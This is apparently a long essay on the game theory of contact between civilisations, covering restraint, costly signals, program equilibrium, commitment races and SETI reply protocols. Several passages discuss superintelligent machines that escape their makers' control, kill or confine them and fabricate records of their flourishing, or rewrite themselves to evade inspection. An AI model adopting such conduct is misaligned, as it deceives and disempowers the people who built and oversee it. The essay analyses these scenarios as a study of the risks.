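Restraint might be a handicap. People who write about the far future often worry that competition rewards power and gradually eliminates everything else that anyone values. A common reply is that a civilisation with good values can copy whatever strategy works for its rivals, gathering resources as ruthlessly as they do and differing only in how it eventually uses them.

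The reply fails against a rival that wants only growth. It might burn an entire galaxy to reach the next one 1 per cent faster, which makes no sense for anyone who wants to live in the galaxy. Bargaining does not help either. Two civilisations that both regret a wasteful race can agree to slow down, but a civilisation that cares only about growth has no such regret. In the game of fear, it attacks regardless of what it believes about the other side, so reassuring it with a pledge does not prevent the attack.

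How much a restrained civilisation would lose depends on the difference in speed. Suppose two civilisations start expanding at the same moment, each keeps what it reaches first, and space does not expand. The faster one eventually surrounds the slower and confines it to a sphere. If it is 1 per cent faster, the sphere's radius is about 50 times the original distance between them. For civilisations that begin a billion light years apart, this is 50 billion light years, three times as far as anything leaving the Earth today can ever travel. Cosmic expansion would therefore stop both civilisations long before a 1 per cent disadvantage mattered much. If the rival is twice as fast, the radius shrinks to two thirds of the original distance, and the slower civilisation loses nearly everything.

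A norm of restraint need not slow a civilisation's expansion by close to half. Leaving room around inhabited worlds means giving up a negligible share of the stars, and probes can pass through a region long before anyone decides how to use it. Rules that required a full survey of each system before the next launch would slow expansion far more. A civilisation worried about pure expanders should accept limits on how it uses territory more readily than limits on how fast it gets there.

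A civilisation could also try to prevent pure expanders from arising among its own settlers. This might require tight control over who may leave and what their descendants may become, which could stifle much else that makes a civilisation worth preserving. If such control also slowed technical progress, the civilisation would be weaker against expanders from elsewhere.

The number of pure expanders also limits what pledges can achieve among the rest. If more than a third of all civilisations are pure expanders, the chance that a random stranger is peaceful is below two thirds even if everyone else keeps the norm perfectly, and attacking is the better choice under the original payoffs. Peace would then depend on telling peaceful strangers from hostile ones. A pure expander should be easier to recognise than most aggressors, because sparing inhabited systems would slow it down, and its only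 reason to spare them would be to deceive someone.

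## Making a commitment believable across interstellar distance

A civilisation planning a surprise attack will send its neighbours the same promise of peace as one that intends to keep it. Game theorists call such messages cheap talk, because they take no resources to send and bind nobody. Cheap talk is useful when both sides want the same thing, as when two drivers agree which side of the road to use, but it fails when one side would gain by deceiving the other.

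*AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, from If Anyone Builds It, the online supplement to a book on the dangers of superintelligent machines, uses a used-car market to illustrate the problem. A working car is worth $10,000 to the buyer and a broken one is worth nothing. The seller knows which it is and asks $8,000. A buyer who cannot tell them apart should pay only if more than 80 per cent of the cars on offer work. If fewer do, even honest dealers sell nothing, although they and their customers would both gain from a sale. A clever dealer may also sell good cars to mechanics and broken ones to everybody else, so an ordinary buyer can learn little even from a dealer's good reputation among experts.

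A peaceful civilisation has the same problem as an honest dealer. To be believed, it has to offer something that a hostile civilisation could not or would not offer.

### Costly signals

Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a party can strengthen its position by giving up some of its freedom. An army that burns the bridge behind it convinces the enemy that it will not retreat. The same reasoning applies to promises of restraint. Schelling imagines a kidnapper who would like to free his victim but fears that the victim will then go to the police. The victim will promise to stay silent, but once free he has no reason to keep that promise. Schelling suggests that the victim confess to a crime, or commit one in front of the kidnapper, so that each man can ruin the other and the kidnapper can believe the promise.

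The political scientist James Fearon distinguished two kinds of costly signal in 1997. A government sinks costs when it spends something it cannot recover, such as the money needed to mobilise an army. It ties its hands when it arranges to suffer later if it breaks its word, for example by making a public pledge that voters will punish it for abandoning. In Fearon's model, governments do better on average by tying their hands. This also makes war more likely because a leader who has made a public threat cannot easily back down, but the same difficulty in backing down is an advantage when the commitment is a pledge of restraint.

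A sunk cost works as a signal when only a peaceful civilisation would be willing to bear it. In the game of fear, suppose the other side will attack unless it sees a convincing signal. A peaceful civilisation that is believed gets 4 instead of 2, a gain of 2. An aggressor that is believed and then attacks gets 3 instead of 2, a gain of 1. A sacrifice that lowers the sender's payoff by between 1 and 2 is therefore worthwhile for the peaceful civilisation but not for the aggressor. But if a successful surprise attack were worth 5, the aggressor would gain 3 by being believed, so any sacrifice worthwhile for the peaceful civilisation would also be worthwhile for the aggressor if both lost the same amount.

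Distance makes past sacrifices hard to interpret. An astronomer might notice that a civilisation has left ten thousand stars unused, but could not easily tell whether these were a tenth of its resources or a millionth. A past sacrifice also doesn't change the sender's later incentives, so a civilisation that gave up half its resources and has since changed its mind is as free to attack as if it had given up nothing.

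Tying one's hands does change later incentives. In the insurance model, the stronger civilisation will keep the norm if the penalty for breaking it exceeds the tenth of all resources that it stands to gain. Somebody has to be able to impose that penalty. A civilisation could agree with its own settlements that they will all turn against any settlement that attacks a stranger. It could also put valuable settlements within a neighbour's reach, much as medieval rulers exchanged hostages.

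Such arrangements last only as long as breaking the commitment would harm the civilisation that made it. A civilisation that outgrows its allies and can bear to lose its hostages is no longer bound, and this is most likely to happen to the strong civilisations that others have most reason to fear. Strangers must also know about the arrangement, which is difficult if it is only a clause in a constitution rather than something they might see, such as a settlement beside a neighbour's star.

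### Reading each other's decision procedures

A stranger would not need to interpret sacrifices if it could see how a civilisation makes its decisions. Tennenholtz formalised this idea in *Program Equilibrium* (2004). Each player submits a computer program to choose for it, and each program can read the text of the others before choosing. The programs are in program equilibrium if no player could do better by submitting a different one.

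The decision whether to adopt the insurance norm is a convenient example because it is a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each civilisation submits one of three programs. The first always adopts the norm, the second never does, and the third, Match, adopts it only if the other program's text is identical to its own. The table gives the payoff to the civilisation that submits the program on the left, assuming that each civilisation is equally likely to be the stronger.

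| | Other submits Always | Other submits Never | Other submits Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Always** | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| **Never** | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| **Match** | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.63 |

Match is the best reply to Match, so if two civilisations both submit it, both will adopt the norm and neither can gain by switching. This works in a single encounter, with no court and no later chance to retaliate. Match also does at least as well as Never against every program in the table. But both submitting Never is an equilibrium too, so transparency makes cooperation possible without guaranteeing it.

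Tennenholtz proved a much more general result. With any number of players, a program equilibrium exists for every achievable outcome that gives each player at least as much as the others could hold it down to. If one player submits a different program, the rest punish it. The result covers very unequal divisions as well as fair ones, so it does not determine which terms the parties should choose.

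Match is useless between civilisations that evolved separately, because they would never write identical program texts. Even two versions of Match written in different programming languages would defect against each other. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) warn that a population of such programs would resemble a war between incompatible cliques. They use logical proof instead of comparing texts. Their program FairBot cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise it defects.

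One might expect two FairBots to get stuck, each waiting for the other. They avoid this because of Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. It holds that if a formal system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P itself. The argument runs as follows:

1. Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates, and B the statement that the second does.
2. Each program's text shows that it cooperates if it finds a proof that the other will. So if A is provable, B is true, and if B is provable, A is true.
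3. It follows that if "A and B" is provable, then "A and B" is true. The system can prove this conditional from the texts alone.
4. By Löb's theorem, the system can therefore prove "A and B". Each FairBot finds the proof and cooperates.

FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, provided the logic it uses proves only true statements. Two versions of FairBot will cooperate with each other even if their makers wrote them in different languages or used somewhat different systems of logic. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* extends this result.

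A 2022 note shows that programs built on different principles can still cooperate, for instance when one searches for proofs and the other simulates its opponent.

Barasz and colleagues prefer a stricter program, PrudentBot. It cooperates only if it can prove both that the other program will cooperate with it and that the other would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot therefore cooperates with FairBot and with itself, but it exploits a program that cooperates unconditionally. Barasz and colleagues defend this by comparing unconditional cooperators to cold viruses, which nobody feels obliged to repay for being mild. Similarly, if a civilisation's norm promises restraint whatever others do, another civilisation that reasons like PrudentBot has no selfish reason to show restraint in return.

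### Knowing which program is in control

In Tennenholtz's model, a shared computer runs the same programs it compares. Civilisations in different star systems would have no such computer. One could transmit a perfect copy of FairBot and then make its decisions in some other way. A stranger who checked every line would learn that the program was good, but not whether the sender used it. Barasz and colleagues acknowledge that perfectly reliable exchange of source code is artificial and that the necessary computations might be intractably long. They regard their theorems as showing that this kind of cooperation is possible, not that it is practical.

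Adopting the norm can be worthwhile even if a stranger's commitment might be false. Suppose a stranger displays a conditional program like FairBot. With probability q it really follows the program, and otherwise it is a fraud that will take whatever it can. If the genuine version could detect a refusal, refusing is worth 0.50 in either case. Adopting the norm is worth 0.63 against a genuine program and 0.47 against a fraud, so adopting is better once q exceeds about 16 per cent. In the game of fear, q must exceed one half. This is less than the two thirds needed before, because a stranger that can detect an attack in advance will not be caught unprepared.

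To raise q, a stranger would want to inspect the machinery as well as the text. *If Anyone Builds It* describes how two superintelligences might do this by jointly supervising the construction of a third that both trust, and handing power to it in small steps. This requires them to be in the same place. From a distance, a stranger could check whether the published program predicts what the civilisation has visibly done over many centuries. That would expose a careless fraud, but not a civilisation that follows the program only until it is strong enough to abandon it.

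A civilisation is also unlikely to have a single program. Its decisions may depend on elections, factions and accidents, and a published constitution may poorly describe how it makes them. Machine civilisations might be easier to read, but for the insurance norm, the important decision comes after one side has become much stronger. A reader would therefore have to predict what today's mind will become, which is harder than understanding it now.

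Openness can also be dangerous. A civilisation that reveals how it decides may reveal its weapons, its aims and the arguments that would manipulate it. A more advanced reader could learn all this while displaying a convincing fake of its own decision procedure. Cryptography offers partial protection, since it can prove that a hidden file has a certain property without revealing the rest. A civilisation could in principle prove that its secret decision procedure contains a rule against striking first, but it would still have to show that this procedure is the one that controls its actions.

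In the hitchhiker's case, only the driver needs to read the other party, because the driver acts first and the traveller could then cheat. This suggests limiting the exposure to whichever party will later have the chance to cheat. Before contact, though, neither civilisation knows which of them that will be, and afterwards the stronger one has the least need to let anyone read it.

### A record of conduct

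A civilisation can offer its past behaviour as evidence that it will keep a commitment, without letting strangers inspect its mind. The most useful evidence is how it has treated those who could not retaliate, because a norm of restraint matters most when one side is helpless. A civilisation that has never met another has few such cases to point to, though a machine superintelligence has at least one in its treatment of the society that built it.

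This is the basis of an argument, sometimes called "preserve progenitors", that a machine with no affection for its makers has a selfish reason to keep them alive, even if it could easily destroy them. The machine cannot rule out meeting other civilisations one day, and it does not know how strong they will be or what they will value. They may see a machine that killed its makers as ruthless, and fight it or refuse to deal with it. If the machine spares its makers, it can still change its mind later, but it could never undo killing them.

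The machine would give up very little by leaving its makers their own star, since the Sun is one of roughly 100 billion stars in the Milky Way. If the good opinion of civilisations it met later were worth a tenth of the galaxy to the machine, leaving its makers the Sun would be worthwhile even if it improved the chance of that good opinion by only one in ten billion.

Sparing its makers would take few of a machine's resources, but this is also the gesture's main weakness as a signal, because a ruthless machine could do it as easily as a restrained one. Suppose 60 per cent of machines are restrained, and that all the restrained machines and 90 per cent of the ruthless ones spare their makers. A stranger that finds the makers alive should raise its estimate that the machine is restrained from 60 per cent to only 62.5 per cent. If it finds them dead, it can be certain that the machine is ruthless.

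Other civilisations would have little reason to trust a machine just because it spared its makers, but they would not trust it at all if it killed them. That may be enough to protect the makers, who benefit from being spared even if other civilisations learn nothing from it. To be trusted, the machine would have to be much more generous, perhaps leaving its makers a large part of the galaxy and real control over that part.

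The record might also be false. A machine could keep its makers alive but force them to look happy, or kill them and fabricate evidence that they were flourishing. A distant telescope might reveal signs of life in a planet's atmosphere, but not whether its inhabitants are free. If strangers expect such deception, they will ignore the record, and the machine will have no reason to keep an honest one.

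Light gives some protection against forgery, because nobody can call it back once it has left. Observers 1,000 light years away see events in their original order, and a machine that decided today to make its past look better could not change the light already on its way to them. To deceive them, it would have to have begun the deception before it had any need for it. This protection covers only what is visible at a distance, such as stars left to a neighbour or wars that scar planets, and not the inner life of a society.

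A further objection is that strangers who can inspect the machine's mind will not need its history. If they find that it spared its makers only to impress strangers, they will not be impressed. But a machine that meets a stranger of unknown strength may refuse inspection, for the reasons already given, and external evidence would then still have some value. The objection is strongest when two advanced machines of similar ability meet in one place and weakest when civilisations only observe each other from afar.

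The argument also depends on strangers caring what happened to a machine's makers. Many of these strangers may be machines that destroyed their own makers, and they might care as little about the fate of humanity as human diplomats do about the treatment of bees. Keeping the makers alive might also be dangerous, since they could build a rival machine or side with an invader. And a machine that keeps them only as evidence has no reason to give them a life they would want. At most, the argument gives a selfish machine one reason among others to let its makers survive.

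### Promises to those who cannot read minds

Some people keep promises even when nobody could detect or punish a breach. If civilisations could have this kind of character, their commitments might hold without any outside incentive.

If Anyone Builds It argues that machines probably would not have the general dislike of cheating that sometimes makes people keep their word at a loss. Humans evolved in groups where the same people dealt with each other repeatedly, so a good reputation was valuable. Natural selection could not easily produce a tendency to keep only the promises that affect one's reputation, so it produced a broader dislike of cheating instead. A machine shaped by a different process could learn to protect its reputation without acquiring that dislike.

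Human honour is also unreliable where power is very unequal. Europeans broke treaties with Native Americans once the tribes could no longer resist, and *If Anyone Builds It* compares this to the last round of a repeated game, when the other player can no longer retaliate. Contact with a much weaker civilisation would be a similar last round. The evolutionary argument leaves some hope for species that lived in groups as humans did, since they may have developed a similar general dislike of cheating. It is doubtful that they would extend it to strangers, because not all human cultures do.

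*Honorable AI*, an online proposal by Kaarel, argues that much stronger promises may be possible. Kaarel imagines humans finding an exceptionally honest machine of about human ability. They offer to let it grow far more powerful if it promises to prevent anyone from building other such machines for 1,000 years and then to leave humanity half the universe. The humans cannot reliably read its mind, and it will soon be too strong to punish. It might have to keep the promise for more than a million years of its own experience.

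Kaarel thinks the machine could make a believable promise if it never lies and can change itself into an agent that will do a particular thing. When the humans ask for the promise, it has to say truthfully whether it will keep it. It prefers the deal to no deal, so it first makes itself into an agent that will keep the promise and then says yes. Nobody has to read its mind at that moment, but somebody must already have good reason to believe that it has both traits.

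To find those grounds, Kaarel would look at how well the machine had kept earlier promises and at what it had written about cases like Parfit's hitchhiker when it did not know anyone was watching. In Kaarel's version of that case, the driver uses a long-range microphone to listen to travellers talking to themselves in the desert, and gives a lift only to those who sincerely plan to pay.

This suggests that a civilisation's private debates are better evidence of its intentions than any message it addresses to other civilisations. Its members need to tell each other the truth in order to plan together, so systematic lying in those debates would harm them. An archive or stray broadcasts of the debates might therefore show what the civilisation intends. But this evidence loses much of its value once the civilisation suspects that outsiders are listening, as any civilisation that has thought seriously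 about contact will.

Identifying a suitable agent would be very hard even with good evidence. Kaarel suggests that at least one in ten billion human-level creatures that evolve on random planets would be honourable enough. If the true figure were that low, a test could wrongly pass only about one in ten billion of the others for an agent that passed to have an even chance of being genuine. Kaarel guesses that fewer than 100,000 living humans would qualify, perhaps fewer than 100, and could not name one person who was more than 90 per cent likely to make such a promise and keep it.

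A commenter called TsviBT doubts that more capable minds would want this trait, because it would be more advantageous to be honest only with those who can detect deception, like a car dealer who sells good cars only to mechanics. TsviBT asks whether someone who could save the Babyeaters' children by tricking the Babyeaters with a false promise ought to do so. Other reasonable agents might not object, in which case the lie would not damage the liar's reputation among them.

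Kaarel replies that an agent known to be honourable even towards those who cannot read it will receive more offers. An agent could falsely claim to be honourable in this way, but it would then also have to lie in its own community's discussions. Kaarel also thinks that growth in intelligence is less likely to make an agent abandon old commitments than to make it refuse to be honest in new dealings. TsviBT answers that this kind of honour is real and valuable among humans, but that it comes from human values rather than from a general principle of rational choice. The two do not reach agreement.

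TsviBT's objection seems stronger when a civilisation can keep its internal discussions separate from what it tells outsiders, as human governments often do. Kaarel's reply works better for a civilisation that has followed a norm for so long that its own institutions depend on it. If such a civilisation broke its commitment to a stranger, its settlements might conclude that they can't trust one another either.

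### Whether a commitment can last for millions of years

By Hanson and colleagues' estimates, a norm adopted today might have to wait 200 million years or more for its first use. If the chance of it being abandoned is the same every century, that chance must be no higher than about one in three million for the norm to have even odds of lasting that long. For even odds of lasting a million years, the chance could be as high as about one in 14,000 per century.

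The risk that a civilisation will abandon a norm may be highest while the civilisation is young and fall once its institutions settle. An outsider with no prior view about how fragile such norms are could use a rule of thumb derived from the work of the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. It gives a norm that has lasted for a given time about an even chance of lasting as long again. A million years of good conduct would then justify moderate confidence in the next million, but very little in the next hundred million.

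A civilisation's successors may abandon its commitments even without a revolution. If Anyone Builds It suggests regarding a young machine and the superintelligence it becomes as different people, and notes that most adults don't feel bound by promises they made at age four. Civilisations may change at least as much. Kaarel is more optimistic, because an agent can improve itself slowly and test each change on copies, which is much easier than creating a trustworthy stranger. But Kaarel also expects that most people given many ways to improve themselves quickly would soon lose their old values.

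A civilisation can preserve the words of a norm by storing many copies and correcting errors in them, but the meaning is harder to protect. Kaarel notes that any precise version of a promise will look foolish later, while a vague one leaves room for self-serving interpretation. For example, a rule never to enter a neighbour's star system might become pointless if both sides came to live mainly between the stars, while a rule never to harm a neighbour would adapt better but depend on whoever decided what counted as harm.

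Settlements add the risk of secession. If a civilisation has 1,000 independent settlements and each has a 99.9 per cent chance of keeping the norm, the chance that all keep it is only 37 per cent. A stranger will probably meet just one settlement at first, but the chance that this one has kept the norm may be less than 99.9 per cent, because settlements at the frontier are not a random sample. If a group that has dropped the norm expands 1 per cent faster than others moving at half the speed of light, it will be a million light years ahead after 200 million years, and strangers in that direction will meet it first.

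The founders can reduce this danger by making the norm a condition of leaving and by giving each settlement a reason to watch the others. They could also build the norm into the probes that carry out the expansion, so that a settlement would have to redesign them to abandon it. Binding descendants this tightly would also preserve any mistake in the original norm, unless the founders left a way to improve it.

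### Humanity's declarations on answering a signal

Humans have already written rules for one part of contact. The International Academy of Astronautics, a non-governmental organisation, has a committee on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI). According to *SETI Post-Detection Protocols* (Garrett, Denning and colleagues, 2025), in 1989 the Academy adopted its first declaration on what to do after a detection. In 1995 the committee drafted a supplement on replying to a signal, and in 2000 the Academy presented both texts to a United Nations committee. A shorter version of the declaration followed in 2010.

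The latest revision is the International Academy of Astronautics' *Declaration of Principles Concerning the Conduct of the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2026), dated 1 June. It asks researchers who detect something to verify it with other observatories and report a confirmed discovery to the public, scientists and the Secretary General of the United Nations. They should cooperate with international consultations, held through the United Nations and other broadly representative bodies, on whether to reply and what to say. Until those consultations are complete, "no reply should be sent".

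A small group of specialists wrote these rules. According to the Academy's press release, International Academy of Astronautics' *Declaration of Principles Concerning the Conduct of the Astronomy-based Search* (2026), more than 350 researchers and practitioners were involved. Garrett and colleagues report that the drafting group invited that many people to comment on the August 2025 draft and received 30 responses to its main form. In an earlier round, about 15 per cent of the committee's members replied. The committee approved the final text in a vote held in December 2025 and January 2026, with very high approval according to the International Astronautical Federation. Garrett, Denning and colleagues later reported that the Academy's Board of Trustees then adopted it.

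The declaration addresses individuals and organisations that take part in the scientific search. It has no signatories because the drafting group decided to treat it as the collective responsibility of the SETI community. Governments, armies and private owners of radio transmitters have not agreed to it. It also sets no penalties. A researcher who replied to a signal without permission might lose the respect of colleagues, or access to a telescope, but only if those colleagues and the telescope's owners chose to act.

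The declaration also has a large gap in coverage, because a footnote excludes messages sent before any confirmed detection. Someone with a powerful transmitter can therefore send a message to a nearby star without breaching the declaration, but a researcher who had first confirmed a signal from that star would be expected to wait. The consultation procedure does not exist yet, since the declaration leaves it to a separate agreement.

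The declaration is a weak commitment, backed only by some professional pressure. Researchers give up nothing by promising not to answer a signal that nobody has received, and their record of compliance proves little because they have never had the chance to break the rule. The declaration also changes often compared with the time an exchange of messages would take. The first version lasted 21 years and the second 16, so at that rate the community might revise its rules five times while waiting for one answer from a planet 50 light years away.

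The press release describes the decision to reply as belonging to all of humanity, but nobody has the authority to make it on humanity's behalf. The United Nations represents governments, and most resolutions of its General Assembly are recommendations. A treaty could bind the states that joined it, but they could usually withdraw. A stranger who received a message from Earth could not tell whether it came from the United Nations or from one person with a large dish. The declaration would not help the stranger predict human conduct either, because it sets out whom researchers should consult before replying and contains no promise about how humanity would treat anyone it met.

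## Conditional commitments and how they can clash

A commitment about how humanity would treat another civilisation can hold whatever that civilisation does, or it can be conditional, meaning that the treatment depends on what the other civilisation does or has committed to. A conditional commitment can reward restraint, but two such commitments can also lead to a war that neither side wanted.

### Four forms of respect

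Suppose respecting a civilisation means at least not attacking it and leaving it a share of the resources. A civilisation could offer this respect on four kinds of terms.

| Form | Whom it protects | Incentive it creates | A civilisation that never heard of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Unconditional:** respect everyone | Everyone, including aggressors | None, because good conduct earns nothing extra | Protected |
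| **Reciprocal:** respect those who respect us | Anyone who leaves us alone | To leave us alone, but not to spare anyone else | Protected if it leaves us alone |
| **Record-based:** respect those who respect others generally | Anyone who has treated others well and, indirectly, their weaker neighbours | To spare the weak, in case someone stronger finds out | Protected if it has treated others well |
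| **Members-only:** respect those who have made this same commitment | Members | To join | Unprotected, however well it behaves |

Unconditional respect reassures strangers most, but an agent that reasons like PrudentBot would exploit it. Reciprocal respect can fail to protect weaker civilisations. In the earlier chain of three civilisations, B can destroy A before the stronger C arrives and still qualify for C's respect, because B has never harmed C.

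Under a record-based commitment, C's treatment of B depends on what B did to A. This gives B a selfish reason to spare A even after defeating it. On the earlier figures, leaving A a tenth lowers B's utility from 1 to 0.95. If C then arrives, B keeps a tenth, worth 0.32, provided it spared A. Otherwise it keeps nothing. So B does better to spare A if it thinks it has more than about a 14 per cent chance of meeting a stronger civilisation that judges by record. This holds even if B has made no such commitment, as long as it believes that C has. But C must be able to find out what happened to A, and it must not count punishing an aggressor as aggression, or civilisations that defend others would lose their own protection.

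A members-only commitment gives others the strongest reason to join, but it can set peaceful civilisations against each other. If ten such commitments are equally common and differ only in wording, nine out of ten meetings between committed strangers will be hostile. The proof-based programs of Barasz and colleagues avoid this problem because they do not need identical wording. Members could also exempt anyone who had never heard of the commitment. That would be fairer, but it would give civilisations a reason to avoid hearing of it, or to pretend they had not.

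### A pledge to share space with those who make it too

*Mitigating the damage from unaligned ASI by cooperating with aliens*, an essay on the discussion forum LessWrong, proposes a members-only commitment for humanity to broadcast. It concerns superintelligent machines, and calls a machine aligned if it pursues the values of the civilisation that built it. Humanity would send out what it knows about building aligned machines, together with a pledge about what its own aligned machine will do on meeting another:

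- If the other machine is not aligned with its makers, ours will fight it.
- If it is aligned, but its makers knew of the pledge and did not adopt it, ours will still fight it, though perhaps less harshly.
- If it is aligned and its makers adopted the pledge, which ours would check by reading its source code, the two will share the universe.

These rules do not cover an aligned machine whose makers never received the message.

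The threat is meant to protect civilisations from their own machines. A machine that has escaped its makers' control may expect to meet pledged civilisations later, and could avoid a war with them by giving its makers some of what they want. If humanity's machine went wrong, it would likewise have reason to fear alien pledgers. The more of the universe the pledgers control, the more such a machine should concede. The essay therefore proposes punishing civilisations that refuse to join, because they benefit from the deterrent without adding to it.

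How much a machine should concede depends on its chance of winning. A civilisation that expands in all directions at a constant speed fills a volume proportional to the cube of the time it has been expanding. The essay assumes that resources grow with this volume and that the chance of winning is proportional to resources. If one machine has been expanding for time t and the other for time u, the first wins with probability

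t³ / (t³ + u³)

A machine twice as old as its rival has eight times the resources and an 89 per cent chance of winning. If it values resources linearly, it should give up to 11 per cent of them to avoid the war. If it is ten times as old, it should give up only 0.1 per cent, though even that could satisfy makers who want little by cosmic standards.

The essay describes the link between resources and victory as a guess. If the larger side wins more often than its share of resources suggests, an old machine should concede less. But resources deep inside a large territory could take millions of years to reach the border, which would help the younger side.

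Critics called the pledge a hawk strategy, which always escalates and succeeds only if the other side backs down. By the essay's own formula, a civilisation a tenth as old as its rival would win about one war in a thousand, yet it would have announced its hostility while still weak and given up the chance to compromise. One critic also thought the best response to blackmail is to ignore it or fight the blackmailer. If so, the pledge could provoke the wars it is meant to deter.

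Another objection was that civilisations cannot assume they will be able to inspect each other's machines, since a machine might rewrite itself whenever a scanner came near. Some well-meaning civilisations might also be unable to comply, because the only way they could build an aligned machine left no room for the pledge. Punishing them would be unjust, and pressing them to include it anyway might lead them to build a misaligned machine.

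The essay's definition of fighting includes both physical war and deliberately creating whatever the other side most wants to avoid. A critic replied that the worst thing that could happen is agents spending resources to make things worse for each other, which is far worse than ordinary competition. This objection is hard to answer because such a threat is most dangerous when it fails to deter the other side and is carried out.

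It is also unclear how to send the message. The essay estimates that radio signals from Earth remain legible for only a few hundred light years. It suggests using a giant mirror to make the Sun appear to flash, or bacteria with the message in their DNA, but concedes that sending the message may require the superintelligence that the message is about. Its author later accepted many of the criticisms and abandoned the idea. A more modest version would drop the threat against non-members and have others judge each machine partly by how it treated its makers.

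### Commitment races

An agent that makes a hawkish pledge ends up at war when it meets another agent that will not yield. *The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) considers agents that choose only by expected consequences and disregard how their options came about. It describes them as both "bullies" and "cowards" because they threaten anyone who might give in, and give in to threats they believe. Whoever commits first can therefore dictate terms. In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, and the one who visibly throws out his steering wheel forces the other to swerve. Both sides would benefit from thinking longer before they commit, but each has a reason to commit first.

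In the game of Chicken, if both drivers throw out their steering wheels at once, they crash. Suppose two civilisations dispute 100 star systems and care only about how many they get. Each can stay flexible or bind itself to demand 60. If both bind themselves, they fight a war that destroys 60 systems and leaves each with 20. The table shows the number of systems one civilisation receives.

| | The other stays flexible | The other demands 60 |
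|---|---|---|
| **Stay flexible** | 50 | 40 |
| **Demand 60** | 60 | 20 |

If h is the chance that the other side has bound itself, demanding 60 systems is worth 60 − 40h systems and staying flexible is worth 50 − 10h. Demanding 60 is better when h is below one third. In the symmetric equilibrium, each side binds itself with probability one third, and they go to war one time in nine. Each side expects about 46.7 systems, although each would get 50 if both stayed flexible.

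Kokotajlo points out that "first" here refers to how much each agent had learned about the other when it committed, not to clock time. If two civilisations 1,000 light years apart bind themselves within the same 1,000 years, neither can have known of the other's commitment when it made its own. According to relativity, the order of the two commitments even depends on the observer's motion. Both civilisations could reach contact convinced that the other must give way.

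Commitments can clash even when neither side is greedy. Kokotajlo imagines two machines that both resolve to punish bullies but disagree about what bullying is. One considers it bullying to demand more than the Nash bargaining solution would give, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have hoped for. When they meet many years later, they are locked into all-out war.

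The difference between these standards can be small. Suppose two civilisations are dividing 100 star systems, and neither gets anything without a deal. One values its share in proportion to the number of systems it gets, and the other by the square root of that number. The Nash solution gives the first civilisation about 67 systems, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives it about 62 and leaves 38 for the second. If each binds itself to the standard that gives it more, they go to war over about five systems.

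Kokotajlo is not sure the problem is serious. Costly fights are fairly rare among humans today, and agents that fell for this kind of argument might be too foolish to be dangerous. But humans can seldom bind themselves for life, while a machine could by altering its own code. In April 2025, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* argued that an agent could resist pressure by not simulating the other side until it had committed itself. Within days its author found a potentially fatal flaw, and he now suggests only that the method might keep a small overlap between demands from leading to disaster.

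### Accepting an unfair offer some of the time

A civilisation that faces a demand for 60 systems gets 40 if it accepts and 20 if it refuses. If it always accepts, everyone will demand 60. If it always refuses, it will fight everyone who has already committed to that demand. A softer policy is to accept with some probability p. The side that demands 60 then expects

60p + 20(1 − p) = 20 + 40p

A civilisation that demands 60 systems expects fewer than the fair 50 whenever p, the probability that the other accepts, is below 0.75. By accepting with a probability just under 0.75, the other civilisation removes the incentive to demand 60 and still expects almost 35 systems if it faces that demand, compared with 20 if it always refuses. Larger demands require more frequent refusal to deter them.

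| Systems demanded | Acceptance probability must be below | What the side facing the demand can expect |
|---|---|---|
| 51 | 0.97 | 48 |
| 55 | 0.86 | 41 |
| 60 | 0.75 | 35 |
| 75 | 0.55 | 23 |

A demand for more than 80 leaves less than a war would, so the civilisation should always refuse it.

The policy also reduces the damage from honest disagreement. If each side believes it deserves 60, each thinks the other's fair share is 40. Each will therefore accept the other's demand for 60 with a probability just below one half. They fight about half the time, whereas two rigid civilisations with the same beliefs would always fight.

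An older version avoids fighting. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, suggests accepting an unfair bargain only if the other side also does worse than it would under a fair one. A civilisation might accept 40 systems if the other took only 49 and 11 went unused. *Cooperative Oracles* later formalised the idea by giving each player a set of outcomes in which it does not feel exploited. Leaving systems unused wastes less than a war, but a civilisation that has bound itself to demand 60 will not settle for 49.

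Random refusal has weaknesses too. The right probability depends on what a war would leave the other side. If that is 40 systems instead of 20, p must be below one half, and if it is 50 or more, refusal does not deter. A civilisation that has just met a stranger will not know this figure. A civilisation using random refusal must also commit to following the random result, because when that result is war, it would still do better to accept 40 systems than to fight and end up with 20. And the policy deters only those who learn of it before they commit. A civilisation that has already bound itself to demand 60, expecting everyone to yield, will go to war at least one time in four.

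### Disclosing secrets on condition

Some wars start because one side does not know how strong the other is. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) considers a country that offers to divide a territory with a neighbour of unknown strength. In a similar case, suppose that a war over 100 star systems would harm each side as much as losing 10 systems, and that the winner would take all 100. A weak neighbour with a 30 per cent chance of winning would accept 20 systems, while a strong one with a 70 per cent chance would insist on 60. If the civilisation making the offer thinks the neighbour is less than two-thirds likely to be strong, its best offer is 20, and a strong neighbour will fight.

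The neighbour could prove its strength by admitting inspectors. But in DiGiovanni and Clifton's example, the inspectors would also discover a weak point that makes a surprise attack possible, so the neighbour keeps them out. DiGiovanni and Clifton propose committing to reveal information only to a party whose own commitment rules out exploiting it. They prove that such commitments can support a range of outcomes similarly wide to that of Tennenholtz's programs, including outcomes that waste nothing.

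The proof assumes that nobody can fake a disclosure, that all parties start with the same estimate of the odds, and that each party's commitment can respond to the others' commitments. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) objects that conditional commitments require agents to reveal their strategies or source code, which may be impractical and may leave them with incompatible systems. Civilisations that have just met would probably face both problems.

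### Keeping the demands but avoiding the war

Two civilisations that fully know each other's strength may still disagree about which will back down. A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how they bargain that leaves neither worse off, however they would otherwise have bargained. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* traces the idea to unpublished 2016 work by the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld.

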